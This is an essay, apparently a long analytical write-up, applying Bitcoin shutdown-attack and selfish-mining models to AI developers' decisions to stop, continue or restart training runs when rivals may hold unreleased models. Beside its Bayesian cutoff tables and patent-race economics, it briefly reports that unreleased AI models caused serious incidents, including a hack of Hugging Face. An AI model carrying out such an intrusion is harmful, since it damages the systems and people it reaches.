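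Scores for models that the public can't use are harder still to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to explain the size of its jump in ability. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had used more computing power, but the analyst could find no reliable estimates of how much recent models had used. The best support for it was a leak about a new tier of models, Capybara, larger than the Opus models. The analyst also suspected that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than an independent evaluator's.

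### The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview for general use in June 2026, about two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. The full delay was longer than the two months outsiders could see, since the company must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

The latest evidence suggests a large gap between developers' unreleased and public models but gives no figure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and neither company disputed the gap in its reply. But people who are alarmed by a model have more reason to talk to a journalist than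 people who find it unremarkable, and "far more powerful" could mean three months of ordinary progress or a year.

Mills points out that some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Proofs like these are the closest thing in AI to a block header, because other people can check them, a company can't fake them, and they show that a strong model exists without revealing how it works. They don't show how much computing power and human help the result took, or whether the model is equally good at work that customers would pay for.

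A developer can also accidentally reveal information about an unreleased model to competitors when the model causes a safety incident. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

For the retraining decision, though, a developer needs to know more than the gap between a rival's internal and public models. If it has strong unreleased models of its own, it also has to compare them with the rival's unreleased models. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI are each well ahead of their own products, but this doesn't show which company is ahead of the other.

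*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in an economic model, citing METR's May 2026 report on companies' internal use of AI agents. The model treats the gap as a fixed delay, after which each internal advance becomes public. Actual delays vary, and some may never end. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, competitors could no longer learn what they had from public releases, even belatedly.

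Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the delay. METR has already piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Such an arrangement informs competitors only if the evaluator may publish its findings soon enough for competitors to act on them.

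### Methods, unfinished runs and decisions to stop

A developer deciding whether to finish a training run would most like to know how its rival trains models, how the rival's current run is going, and whether the rival has abandoned it, but outsiders mostly learn these things by chance.

SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of the next model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and repeated the claim in its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Satellite pictures could not have shown this, because a cluster with faulty or awkward chips needs the same cooling as one that works well. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes the leak as important because Liang was so specific. The analysis still had to test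 his technical claims against public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data, because a specific rumour is as easy to invent as a vague one, though easier to check.

Papers are safer sources on methods, but the developer chooses what goes into them. A company can publish a technique once it is no longer an advantage and omit the designs that failed, so a competitor may spend months on an approach its rival has already abandoned. A researcher who changes employers also knows which designs failed. That knowledge is hard to fake and can be very detailed, but it ends on the researcher's last day, and confidentiality agreements limit what the new employer can properly use.

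Theft would provide better information than any of these. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which teams acted as governments and AI companies. Stealing models or secret methods was among the most common moves. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down, and the organisers concluded that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed view of what is going on. The games are weak evidence of how often real companies steal, because players risk nothing by trying it, but they do suggest that people in a developer's position quickly find public information inadequate.

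Decisions to stop are probably the hardest to observe, except in construction. Satellite pictures showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. For training runs, outsiders depend largely on what the company tells them. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first large stage of a training run, to improve security. A competitor would struggle to confirm this from outside, because the cooling fans keep running if the developer uses the same chips for experiments or for serving customers.

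In Bitcoin mining, hour-long gaps between blocks occur by chance every few days, but three hours without a new block would be strong evidence that most miners had switched off. An AI developer, by contrast, could abandon a training run and look just as busy for months. Competitors would eventually notice that the expected model hadn't appeared, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had given up on it or had finished it and kept it private.

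## The shutdown rule for training runs with noisy signals

The shutdown model needs one small change to cover a developer who isn't certain that a rival has a hidden lead. Deciding what the model's terms stand for when competitors are training AI models instead of mining blocks is harder than making that change.

### Matching the terms

| Shutdown attack on a currency | Competing AI developers | Match |
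|---|---|---|
| Hidden block | Finished model that a rival hasn't released | Close |
| Block header | Credible evidence that the model exists | Loose |
| Running cost | Remaining cost of the training run | Close |
| Return per dollar (ω) | Expected revenue per remaining dollar of training, if no rival holds a hidden lead | Close, but hard to measure |
| Rushing ability (γ) | Share of customers who choose the rival's model when two comparable ones appear | Loose |
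| Attacker's share (a) | Share of customers who would stay with the rival in any case | Loose |

A developer with a hidden model, like a miner with a hidden block, has already paid for the work and can wait to see what others do. Meanwhile, the others spend money on a model or block that may come second. But blocks are interchangeable, whereas a hidden model could be worse, slightly better, or far better than the one another developer is training.

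An attacker can also release a hidden block within a second, while a company may never release a hidden model. According to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Mills's article, Anthropic and OpenAI have trouble establishing that their strongest models are safe enough for the public. A model that stays inside the company doesn't compete for customers directly, so q in the stopping rule must be the probability that a rival has such a model and will release it in time to compete. If a developer is 80 percent sure the model exists and gives it a 60 percent chance of coming out in time, q is 0.48.

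Rushing ability is a looser match, because miners support whichever of two tied blocks reached them first, while customers compare quality and price and may take months to switch. The prize also works differently. A miner whose block has 40 percent of the hash power behind it has a 40 percent chance of the whole reward, while a developer whose model attracts 40 percent of the customers gets 40 percent of the sales. The two are worth the same on average if competition doesn't reduce total sales, so the mining formula still works for a developer who cares only about expected profit.

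In mining, the attacker's share a determines both how soon the attacker finds a block to hide and the minimum support the attacker has in a race. For AI developers, these depend on separate quantities. A rival's share of computing power affects how likely the rival is to have a lead, so this share belongs in q. Once both models are on sale, the rival's minimum support is the number of customers who would stay with it regardless, perhaps because they have long contracts or have built their software around its models.

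The return per dollar means the same thing for a developer as for a miner, but a miner can treat it as a reliable average because it makes the same small bet repeatedly. A training run is a single large bet, and a developer that stops the run will never learn how accurate its estimate of ω was.

A large miner can end a standstill by finding a block. AI development has no such standstill, because customers keep buying and other companies keep training while one company holds back a model. The simpler rule for very small miners is therefore the one to adapt.

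### Evidence in place of a header

Research on patents has a close equivalent of the header. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away any technology. Kocourek's real-life examples include a drug company that publishes audited trial results but no details of the drug, and Samsung's video of a working folding phone. A firm can't prove that it hasn't made a breakthrough.

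In April 2026 Anthropic came fairly close to publishing a header without its block. Its 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported much higher test scores than its previous model's, and said this large increase in ability was why Anthropic wouldn't make the model generally available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never published a system card without releasing the model commercially.

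A competitor with only the card would have depended largely on Anthropic's own measurements, but other evidence was easier to check. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to a program's makers, and the makers could confirm them. Selected organisations could also use the model, so a competitor with contacts at one of them could probably have become almost certain of the model's ability within weeks.

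Competitors also learned from the announcement that the selected organisations would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. *Behold Mythos!*, from the same outlet, gives prices 60 percent lower, $10 and $50, for Claude Fable 5, the public model that followed in June. A developer that had used the April prices to value its own unfinished model would have badly overestimated ω, unless the lower prices brought in many more customers.

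A header is equally good evidence whoever posts it. Mirkin and colleagues point out that an attacker could announce a shutdown attack publicly without revealing its identity, for example through a server that nobody can link to it. The credibility of a claim about an unreleased model depends much more on who makes it. An anonymous claim is weak evidence, but a well-known company's claim is more credible because the company risks embarrassment if the model never appears.

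### Why a rival announces

Unlike a shutdown attacker, an AI company that describes an unreleased model usually has commercial reasons for doing so, such as attracting customers, investors or staff. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a tool for finding and fixing security flaws, and committed $100 million in usage credits to that work. If the announcement had led a competitor to abandon a training run, that would have been a side effect.

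The rival's motive affects how far the developer should believe its announcement, because a company that is raising money has a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities, and one that fears regulation has a reason to understate them. The motive doesn't change how many customers the developer would lose to the model.

Economists have also studied announcements meant to influence competitors. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) models a leading firm that announces a pending patent application to affect what its follower sells and researches. Kocourek finds that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already revealed one and research is hard enough that the rival is probably still behind. Kocourek defines difficulty as the cost of research effort times the discount rate, divided by the value of the patent. Below about 0.11, firms never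 reveal a breakthrough, and above about 0.17, they reveal it at once. In between, each firm may delay, hoping that the other will reveal first. A rival's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to reveal.

Mirkin and colleagues call their attack a form of sabotage. For AI developers, it's better to keep that word for damage to the project itself, such as corrupting a competitor's training data or disabling its chips. Such damage makes the run more expensive or the model worse, even if the victim never notices, and would lower ω in the stopping rule. An announcement leaves the project intact and affects the decision only if the developer believes it.

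### The posterior cutoff

Take a small developer whose choice doesn't affect what anyone else does. Assume, as in mining, that past work gives no head start and that the developer cares only about expected profit. If no rival has a hidden lead, each further dollar of training returns ω. If a rival has one, the developer loses a fraction g of that revenue, where, as before,

g = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − a),

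so each dollar returns ω(1 − g). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

(1 − q)ω + qω(1 − g) = ω(1 − qg).

The developer should stop when this is below 1, which means when

q > (1 − 1/ω) / g.

The numerator is the share of its expected revenue the developer can afford to lose, and the denominator is the share a hidden lead would take. With a valid header, q = 1, and the rule becomes the one for a very small miner.

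The next table is an illustration with mining numbers, not an estimate for any AI company. It uses a = 0.2 and Mirkin and colleagues' return of $1.47 for March 2020, so the developer can afford to lose 32 percent of its revenue.

| Share of free customers who choose the rival (γ) | Revenue lost to a hidden lead (g) | Stop if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | never |
| 1/4 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 60% | 0.53 |
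| 3/4 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.32 |

At γ = 0, no evidence is strong enough to make the developer stop, because even if the rival certainly had a lead, the developer would lose only 20 percent of its revenue. At γ = 1, the developer should stop while it still thinks the rival probably has no lead.

The cutoff is also sensitive to ω, the number developers know least about. At γ = 1/2, the cutoff is 0.28 for a return of $1.20 and 0.83 for a return of $2.00. Above $2.50, the developer should finish the run even if it is certain of the lead. Two developers who agree completely about a rival could therefore make opposite choices because one is more optimistic about sales.

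Stopping is also more attractive if the money and chips have another good use. If the next best project returns s dollars per dollar, s replaces 1 in the comparison, and the cutoff becomes (1 − s/ω)/g. A developer that could earn $1.20 per dollar elsewhere should stop at 0.31 instead of 0.53. (As with restarts, this comparison works only if the two projects would use about the same amount of money.)

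A slow release by the rival, by contrast, raises the cutoff. Suppose the rival takes two months, as Anthropic did after Mythos Preview, and the developer's model earns its revenue evenly over a year. The two models then compete for ten of the twelve months. At γ = 1/2, the loss drops from 60 to 50 percent of revenue, and the cutoff rises from 0.53 to 0.64.

### False alarms

To use the cutoff, a developer has to turn evidence into a value of q. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it gives a rival a 20 percent chance of having a hidden lead before any news arrives. It then hears a leak about the rival's test results. Such leaks appear in 90 percent of cases in which the lead is real (the hit rate), and in a fraction f of cases in which it isn't (the false-alarm rate). By Bayes' rule,

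q = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8f).

The table keeps ω = 1.47, a = 0.2 and γ = 1/2, so the cutoff is 0.53.

| False-alarm rate (f) | Posterior (q) | Return on each further dollar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $0.59 | Stop |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | $0.86 | Stop |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | $1.00 | Nearly indifferent |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | $1.09 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | $1.20 | Continue |

Suppose 100 developers are in this position, each with a dollar left to spend. Twenty face a real lead, and 18 of those hear the leak. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1, another 8 hear it although there is no lead. If all 26 stop, the 18 save 41 cents each and the 8 give up 47 cents each, which leaves the group $3.66 better off. If the false-alarm rate is 0.3, there are 24 false alarms, and stopping costs the group $3.86.

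The developer in this example should stop only if the leak is at least 4.6 times as likely when the lead is real as when it isn't. Weaker signals can reach that level together if they are independent. A signal with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 is three times as likely when the lead is real, so two such signals together are nine times as likely, the same as one signal with a rate of 0.1. A developer that has read both Mills's article and IT之家's summary should count them as one signal because they carry the same report.

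Some false alarms could be bluffs rather than honest mistakes. Suppose a rival with no lead can easily produce the same kind of leak and gains if competitors stop. More rivals will then do it, until about a fifth of those without a lead are sending false signals. At that point, a developer with these numbers has no reason to stop when it hears a signal. Companies with real leads can't discourage anyone unless they can offer evidence that a bluffer can't copy. Miners don't have this problem because nobody can fake a header.

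### Threatening and hiding

A shutdown attacker needs the other miners to believe that the hidden block exists so that they stop mining, whereas a selfish miner benefits when they keep mining and waste their work.

The same cutoff therefore matters both to a rival that wants to scare the developer into stopping and to one that wants to stay hidden so that the developer continues. When a lead is real, the developer stops 90 percent of the time if the false-alarm rate is 0.1. If the rate is 0.3, it never stops, although it hears about real leads just as often. The added noise works against the first rival and protects the second. A developer that continues in these cases gets back only 59 cents per dollar.

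Research on mining pools supports the point about hiding. Lee and Kim (2018) found in *Pooled Mining Makes Selfish Mining Tricky* that a selfish miner loses revenue when others exploit the information its pool reveals to members. The pool that Zhang and colleagues design releases its hidden blocks all at once, because this earns the same as releasing them one by one and is harder to detect. A selfish miner that wants others to join its branch, as in the attack Yu and colleagues describe, has to give up some secrecy.

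Selfish miners have another reason to hide. Bahrani and Weinberg argue that if users detect selfish mining, the currency may lose value, so the attacker could end up with more coins that are worth less in dollars. The attacker could hedge by betting that the price will fall, but it can't be sure how the market will react. Nobody seems to know how large this risk is. Bahrani and Weinberg mention evidence that F2Pool, a large mining pool, manipulated block timestamps on Ethereum, and call for research on whether the discovery harmed the pool or the currency.

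AI companies risk less than miners if they are discovered, because withholding a model doesn't break any rules. News of a strong unreleased model might even please investors. But AI companies also gain less from secrecy, because AI has no difficulty adjustment that turns competitors' wasted work into profit. Hiding a model helps the leader mainly if a competitor who knew about it would do something more harmful to the leader than finishing its current run, such as restarting with a design that targets the model's weaknesses. The leader must also weigh this benefit against the sales it loses while it waits.

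### Falling behind without noticing

If a rival hides its progress perfectly, a developer gets no signal. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Guo Bai, 2022; not the Bai who studied several selfish miners) analyses this situation. Two firms pay for research to find out whether a technology, such as self-driving cars, is worth launching. A firm launches if it finds proof that the technology is worth launching and quits if it finds proof that it isn't. Neither firm sees the other's findings, launch or exit. The first to launch earns more, so a firm may carry on for months without knowing that it has lost the advantage.

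The firms' behavior depends on whether a late launch can still make money. If it can, and the firms start out moderately unsure about the technology, they research for a while and then launch at a random moment, because a predictable launch date would give a firm's rival a reason to launch just before it.

If a late launch loses money, Bai finds an equilibrium in which both firms quit at a fixed time, even if neither has found anything. Let u be the profit from launching first when the technology works, and let Δ be the amount a firm loses by being second, where Δ is greater than u. Each firm launches as soon as it finds proof that the technology works, and it finds such proof at a rate h. The chance that a rival has already launched by time t is then 1 − e^(−ht). Launching stops being worthwhile when this chance reaches u/Δ, which happens at

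T = (1/h) ln[Δ / (Δ − u)].

This is the same cutoff as in the shutdown rule. Per dollar of training, a developer makes u = ω − 1 if it has no hidden rival, and a hidden lead costs it Δ = ωg. Dividing u by Δ gives the cutoff, (1 − 1/ω)/g. Here, however, q rises with time alone, without a header or a leak.

For example, with the earlier numbers and a rival that needs a year on average to succeed, the developer should quit after about nine months without success at γ = 1/2, and after less than five months at γ = 1. Bai treats several rivals as one larger opponent, so three equally fast rivals would reduce the nine months to three.

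Bai's firms never see each other launch, which is too pessimistic for AI, because companies do eventually release most of their models. In Kocourek's patent race, the first breakthrough is secret, but the patent is public. A long silence then has two possible explanations. The rival has had more time to make its first breakthrough, but if it had made one long ago, it would probably have a patent by now. Let p be the probability that the rival has made the first breakthrough, given that no patent has appeared. With e₀ as the rate at which the rival makes the first breakthrough and e₁ as the rate at which it goes on to the patent, p changes at the rate

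(1 − p)(e₀ − pe₁).

The firms in Kocourek's model adjust their effort over time, and p levels off below 1. If the rates are constant and the second stage is faster than the first, p levels off at e₀/e₁.

Suppose the first breakthrough represents finishing a model and the patent represents releasing it. If a rival takes a year on average to finish a model and six months to release it, p never rises above 0.50, which is below the cutoff of 0.53, so silence alone is never a reason to stop. If the release takes nine months on average, p passes the cutoff after about 17 months of silence; if it takes two years, p does so after 11 months. Longer secret testing therefore makes a rival's silence more worrying, although it also gives a developer that continues more time to sell its own model first.

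## Where progress and prizes differ from mining

A miner that searches for an hour without success is no closer to finding a block, and under Bitcoin's rules a block that loses its race earns nothing. The cutoff for small developers relies on both assumptions, but neither fits a training run. A developer halfway through a run has only half of it left to pay for, and a model that comes second can still attract customers. Without these assumptions, developers are much harder to stop than miners. The examples below use the earlier mining numbers, ω = 1.47 and g = 0.6, and are not estimates for any AI company.

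### Progress that the developer keeps

Let x be the fraction of the run's cost that the developer has already paid, and let ω be the expected revenue per dollar of the run's whole cost. In a run that costs one dollar in total, the developer still has to spend 1 − x and expects to earn ω(1 − qg). It should stop when that revenue is less than the remaining cost, which means when

q > (1 − (1 − x)/ω) / g.

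The money already spent still doesn't count, but the remaining money now buys a whole model, and there is less of it to spend.

| Share of the run completed (x) | Return per remaining dollar, no hidden lead | Return per remaining dollar, certain hidden lead | Stop if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.47 | $0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10% | $1.63 | $0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20% | $1.84 | $0.74 | 0.76 |
| 30% | $2.10 | $0.84 | 0.87 |
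| 40% | $2.45 | $0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | $2.94 | $1.18 | never |

A developer that is more than about 41 percent of the way through a run will finish it even if it learns for certain of a hidden lead. If it spreads its spending evenly over eight months, the news has to arrive in roughly the first three months to change its decision. Weaker evidence has to arrive even earlier. The leak with a false-alarm rate of 0.1, which raised q to 0.69, is enough to stop a new run but not one that is more than 14 percent complete.

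A block header discourages a miner just as much whenever it arrives, but a company that wants to discourage other developers has to reach them early in their training runs. Most of the evidence that developers get about each other's models comes late.

This assumes that the finished model will be worth as much as the developer expected at the start. Suppose instead that competitors' releases halve its value by the time the run is half complete. Expected revenue and remaining cost have then both halved, so the return per remaining dollar is back to $1.47 and the cutoff is back to 0.53, the same as for a new run.

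### What second place is worth

Mirkin and colleagues credit Ethereum's payments for losing blocks with protecting the network. Similarly, customers may still pay the developer of the second-best AI model.

Let v be the revenue of a model that comes second, as a fraction of what it would have earned by coming first. Here g has its mining meaning, the chance of losing the race. A hidden lead then costs the developer g(1 − v) of its expected revenue instead of g, and it should stop a new run when

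q > (1 − 1/ω) / (g(1 − v)).

Once v is above about 0.47, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no news stops the run. (If g stands for the share of customers who would choose the rival, it already leaves the developer the revenue from the rest. In that case v should count only further income, such as licence fees.)

The next table combines second-place value with progress. Each entry is the value of q above which the developer should stop.

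| Share of the run completed (x) | v = 0 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.81 | never |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.95 | never |
| 30% | 0.87 | never | never |

If second place earns 40 percent as much as first, a hidden lead can stop a run only in its first few weeks.

Several companies sell competing AI models at the same time, so v is clearly above zero. Their revenues don't show how large v is, because nobody sees what the same model would have earned without its stronger competitor. Economists therefore have to assume an answer in their models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that two AI firms earn profits that rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, but always stay positive. In its main example, the firms split a prize according to their technology levels.

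Under the simplest rule of that kind, a firm at level 80 facing one at level 100 gets 80/180, or 44 percent, of the prize. Second place is worth four fifths of first (v = 0.8), and the developer should not stop even a new run, whatever news arrives. If customers care more about quality, so that shares are proportional to the fifth power of the levels, the weaker firm gets 25 percent, v drops to 0.33, and the developer should stop a new run when q is above 0.79. The firms' technology is the same in both cases, so a developer needs information about its customers' preferences as well as its rival.

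Only income that depends on finishing the run belongs in v. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models two firms racing for a patent when the loser can imitate the winner's discovery. As imitation becomes more valuable, both firms spend less on research. If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and at no cost, the race becomes a waiting game in which each firm prefers to let the other do the research. An AI developer that could copy most of a rival's model after release would be in a similar position. The income from copying would give it a reason to stop its own run, although to outsiders that income would look like a reward for coming second.

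### Restarting with a changed design

A developer with a good alternative may give up a run that is still worth finishing. Suppose that the run is a quarter complete, second place earns nothing, and a restart with a changed design would make a profit of 0.20, measured as a fraction of the original run's cost. Finishing the old run would make

1.47(1 − 0.6q) − 0.75 = 0.72 − 0.88q.

| Probability of a hidden lead (q) | Profit from continuing | Profit from restarting | Best choice |
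|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Continue |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Restart |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.20 | Restart |

The developer should restart when q is above 0.59. Without the option to restart, it should continue until q reaches 0.82. Between these two values, it abandons a run that would probably have made money, much as a miner leaves a profitable currency for a more profitable one. When it can restart, learning for certain of a hidden lead can also lead it to end a run that is up to 61 percent complete, compared with 41 percent when the only alternative is to stop.

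The example assumes that the rival's hidden model takes no revenue from the new design. Suppose instead that it does, and that the restart costs as much as the original run and would earn 1.20 if no rival had a lead. If a hidden lead would take more than about a fifth of that revenue, restarting is never the best choice, because by the time the old run looks bad enough to abandon, the new one looks bad too. Restarting in response to a rival therefore makes sense only if the new design largely avoids competing with the rival's model.

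A laggard may also prefer a design with less certain results. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a 1987 paper, finds that a firm that has fallen behind is more likely than the leader to choose a riskier path that takes the same effort on average. Suppose the rival's model has a quality of 100 and the developer's current run will reach 80. A new design has equal chances of reaching 120 or 40. Both designs average 80, but only the new one can win. If second place pays well, however, the gamble is much less appealing.

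Even without a rival, a developer can have a reason to start again, because hardware and training methods improve during the run. In Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, a researcher has to finish a model by a deadline and chooses when to start. Starting early gives more time to train, and starting late gives better chips and methods. If the computing power that a budget effectively buys grows at a rate G, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T collects an amount proportional to

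e^(GS) × (T − S).

This is largest when the run lasts 1/G. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) estimate that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. Together these rates give G = 1.40 per year and a longest sensible run of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. They also found that training times were growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

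The same growth rates show when a restart would finish sooner than the old run. If a six-month run is two months old, a fresh run with current chips and methods would need about 4.8 months to reach the same result, while the old one needs only four more. If a twelve-month run is three months old, a restart would take about 8.5 months, compared with the nine that remain. So ordinary progress is a reason to restart only if the original run was planned to be too long, and even then restarting saves just a couple of weeks.

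A rival's release can change this by revealing a better method. If the method halves the computing power required, a developer two months into a six-month run could restart and finish in 2.4 months instead of four. Restarting would remain faster until a little after the fourth month. Such a release can therefore lead competitors to abandon runs they would have continued if they knew only that a rival was ahead.

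Developers can benefit from some improvements without restarting a training run. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* points out that a run already in progress can adopt new hardware and software almost as well as a new one. New runs benefit most from changes to the model's architecture or training data. That weakens the case for restarting to get faster chips, but not for restarting with a changed design.

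Companies in other industries sometimes announce such changes of plan. Doraszelski recalls that when the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a processor with unusually low power consumption in 2000, Intel promised a version of its existing Pentium III to match it by mid-2001, and announced a set of new technologies for 2002 or 2003. Intel thus adapted its current design and also began a different one. An AI developer whose chips are all in use for one run has less freedom to do both, and its choice would be hard to see from outside.

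### Withholding without a difficulty adjustment

Progress and second-place value affect a developer who might stop. The missing difficulty adjustment affects the rival who is hiding a model.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco break selfish mining into cycles, each of which starts and ends with everyone working on the same public chain. In a cycle, the attacker either collects a reward for every block it found or loses exactly one of them, to a competing block in a tie. The loss happens with probability

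a(1 − a)²(1 − γ).

For an attacker with 30 percent of the hash power and γ = 1/2, that is about 7 cycles in 100. Nothing offsets these losses until the difficulty falls, so the usual share threshold, (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), applies only after that. If the difficulty never changed, an attacker with less than half the hash power would lose money at any γ below 1 and break even at γ = 1.

With the adjustment, an attacker can recover its early losses fairly quickly. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate that at γ = 1/2 the shortest possible wait is about 24 days, which requires about 43 percent of the hash power. An attacker with 10 percent and γ = 0.9 needs ten weeks. Sarenche and colleagues plot the result for a real pool with 29 percent. Its members would be ahead a couple of weeks into the attack if other miners had some incentive to support the pool's blocks.

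Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose a repair for Bitcoin that would remove the repayment. Miners would report stale blocks, and the software would count them when setting the difficulty, so wasted work would no longer lower it. Selfish mining would still be possible, but it would always earn less than honest mining. An AI developer that holds back a model is like a selfish miner after this repair. It loses sales while the model is hidden, and no rule repays it for the work its competitors waste.

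The AI industry could still have an indirect substitute for Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment. Bai and colleagues describe that adjustment as a feedback control system, and a substitute would also have to respond to wasted work.

Falling training costs are a reason to start later, but they give no extra reward for withholding a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how long the computing power needed for a given level of performance takes to halve, ranging from six to eight months. Costs fall for every developer, whether or not anyone hides a model, and they would fall faster if developers shared their methods.

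Prices for chips and staff are a closer match to mining, since they could fall if competitors gave up. But a hidden model would keep these prices up, because competitors who don't know about it continue training at full cost. A company that scares its rivals into stopping would benefit from lower prices, so this effect applies to the shutdown attack.

Customers' spending is the most plausible substitute for mining's difficulty adjustment. In mining, the adjustment eventually restores all of the income lost to stale blocks. In AI, customers who would have bought a wasted model might spend the money on another one. The table shows how the threshold for Eyal and Sirer's strategy at γ = 1/2 would change if a given fraction of the lost income returned in this way and sellers divided it in the same proportions as the rest. The illustration treats customers' money as if it were block rewards.

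| Share of lost income that returns | Smallest share at which withholding pays |
|---|---|
| 100% (Bitcoin) | 25% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 0% | none below 50% |

If customers have a fixed budget for AI and will spend it on whatever is available, AI is close to the first row. If they buy only when a model is good enough for their needs, a wasted model means a lost sale, and AI is close to the last row. Most companies probably have both kinds of customers, so the threshold rises but still exists.

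Withholding could also be profitable for a reason that the proof excludes. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) states the result for a fixed reward per block. When rewards differ, a miner might earn more by winning the more valuable blocks. AI models differ in value far more than blocks do, and a model's value depends on when it comes out. A developer may also use a hidden model to help build the next one, whereas a hidden block is useless until its owner publishes it. A developer that withholds a model for this purpose profits from its own work, even if its competitors waste none of theirs.

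### When a laggard quits

So far we have assumed that the developer is too small to affect anyone else's choice. Two large developers also have to consider which of them would give up first. Economists studied this question for patents in the 1980s, and progress matters in most of their models.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can be decisive. In the paper's first model, each firm's chance of a discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both continued to the end would make losses. If both continue for a while, the earlier starter will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does, and the later starter will then have to quit. Since both firms can foresee this, the later starter quits at the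 beginning, even though it might have been lucky and won.

The result holds only if the market is too small for both firms to continue profitably. Fudenberg and colleagues note that otherwise neither firm could drive the other out. This requirement is the patent-race version of the condition on v. A developer that expects to make money in second place has no reason to leave just because a competitor is ahead.

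It also depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Their second model divides research into two stages, and everyone learns when a firm completes the first. A less experienced firm can finish the first stage early by luck and become the favourite, and the former leader may then quit. The follower therefore sometimes stays in the race for a limited time, hoping for a breakthrough, and leaves if none comes.

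In their third model, firms have to cover a fixed number of steps and see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would take two and tie for the prize. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for speed it didn't need. Both firms therefore have to randomize. The leader takes one step 60 percent of the time. The follower quits 60 percent of the time and otherwise takes two steps, and on average it makes nothing.

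A follower two or more steps behind always quits in this model. As the delay gets shorter, a follower must be closer to the leader to surprise it, and in the limit any lead makes the follower give up. AI developers learn of each other's progress late and imperfectly, which by this reasoning should keep more laggards in the race. Better information would save a developer who is behind the cost of a hopeless run, but it would also leave the leader with less competition.

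Later models give similar results about who quits and who works harder. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go, so the side closer to the finish doesn't always win. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty and finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race.

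Doraszelski mostly finds the reverse. In that model, a firm can succeed at any moment, and its chance depends on its current effort and accumulated knowledge. A firm with a lot of knowledge can spend less because its past work keeps giving it a chance of success. The follower has less knowledge to rely on and spends more to catch up. But if knowledge brings increasing returns, a follower who knows very little spends less than the leader at first.

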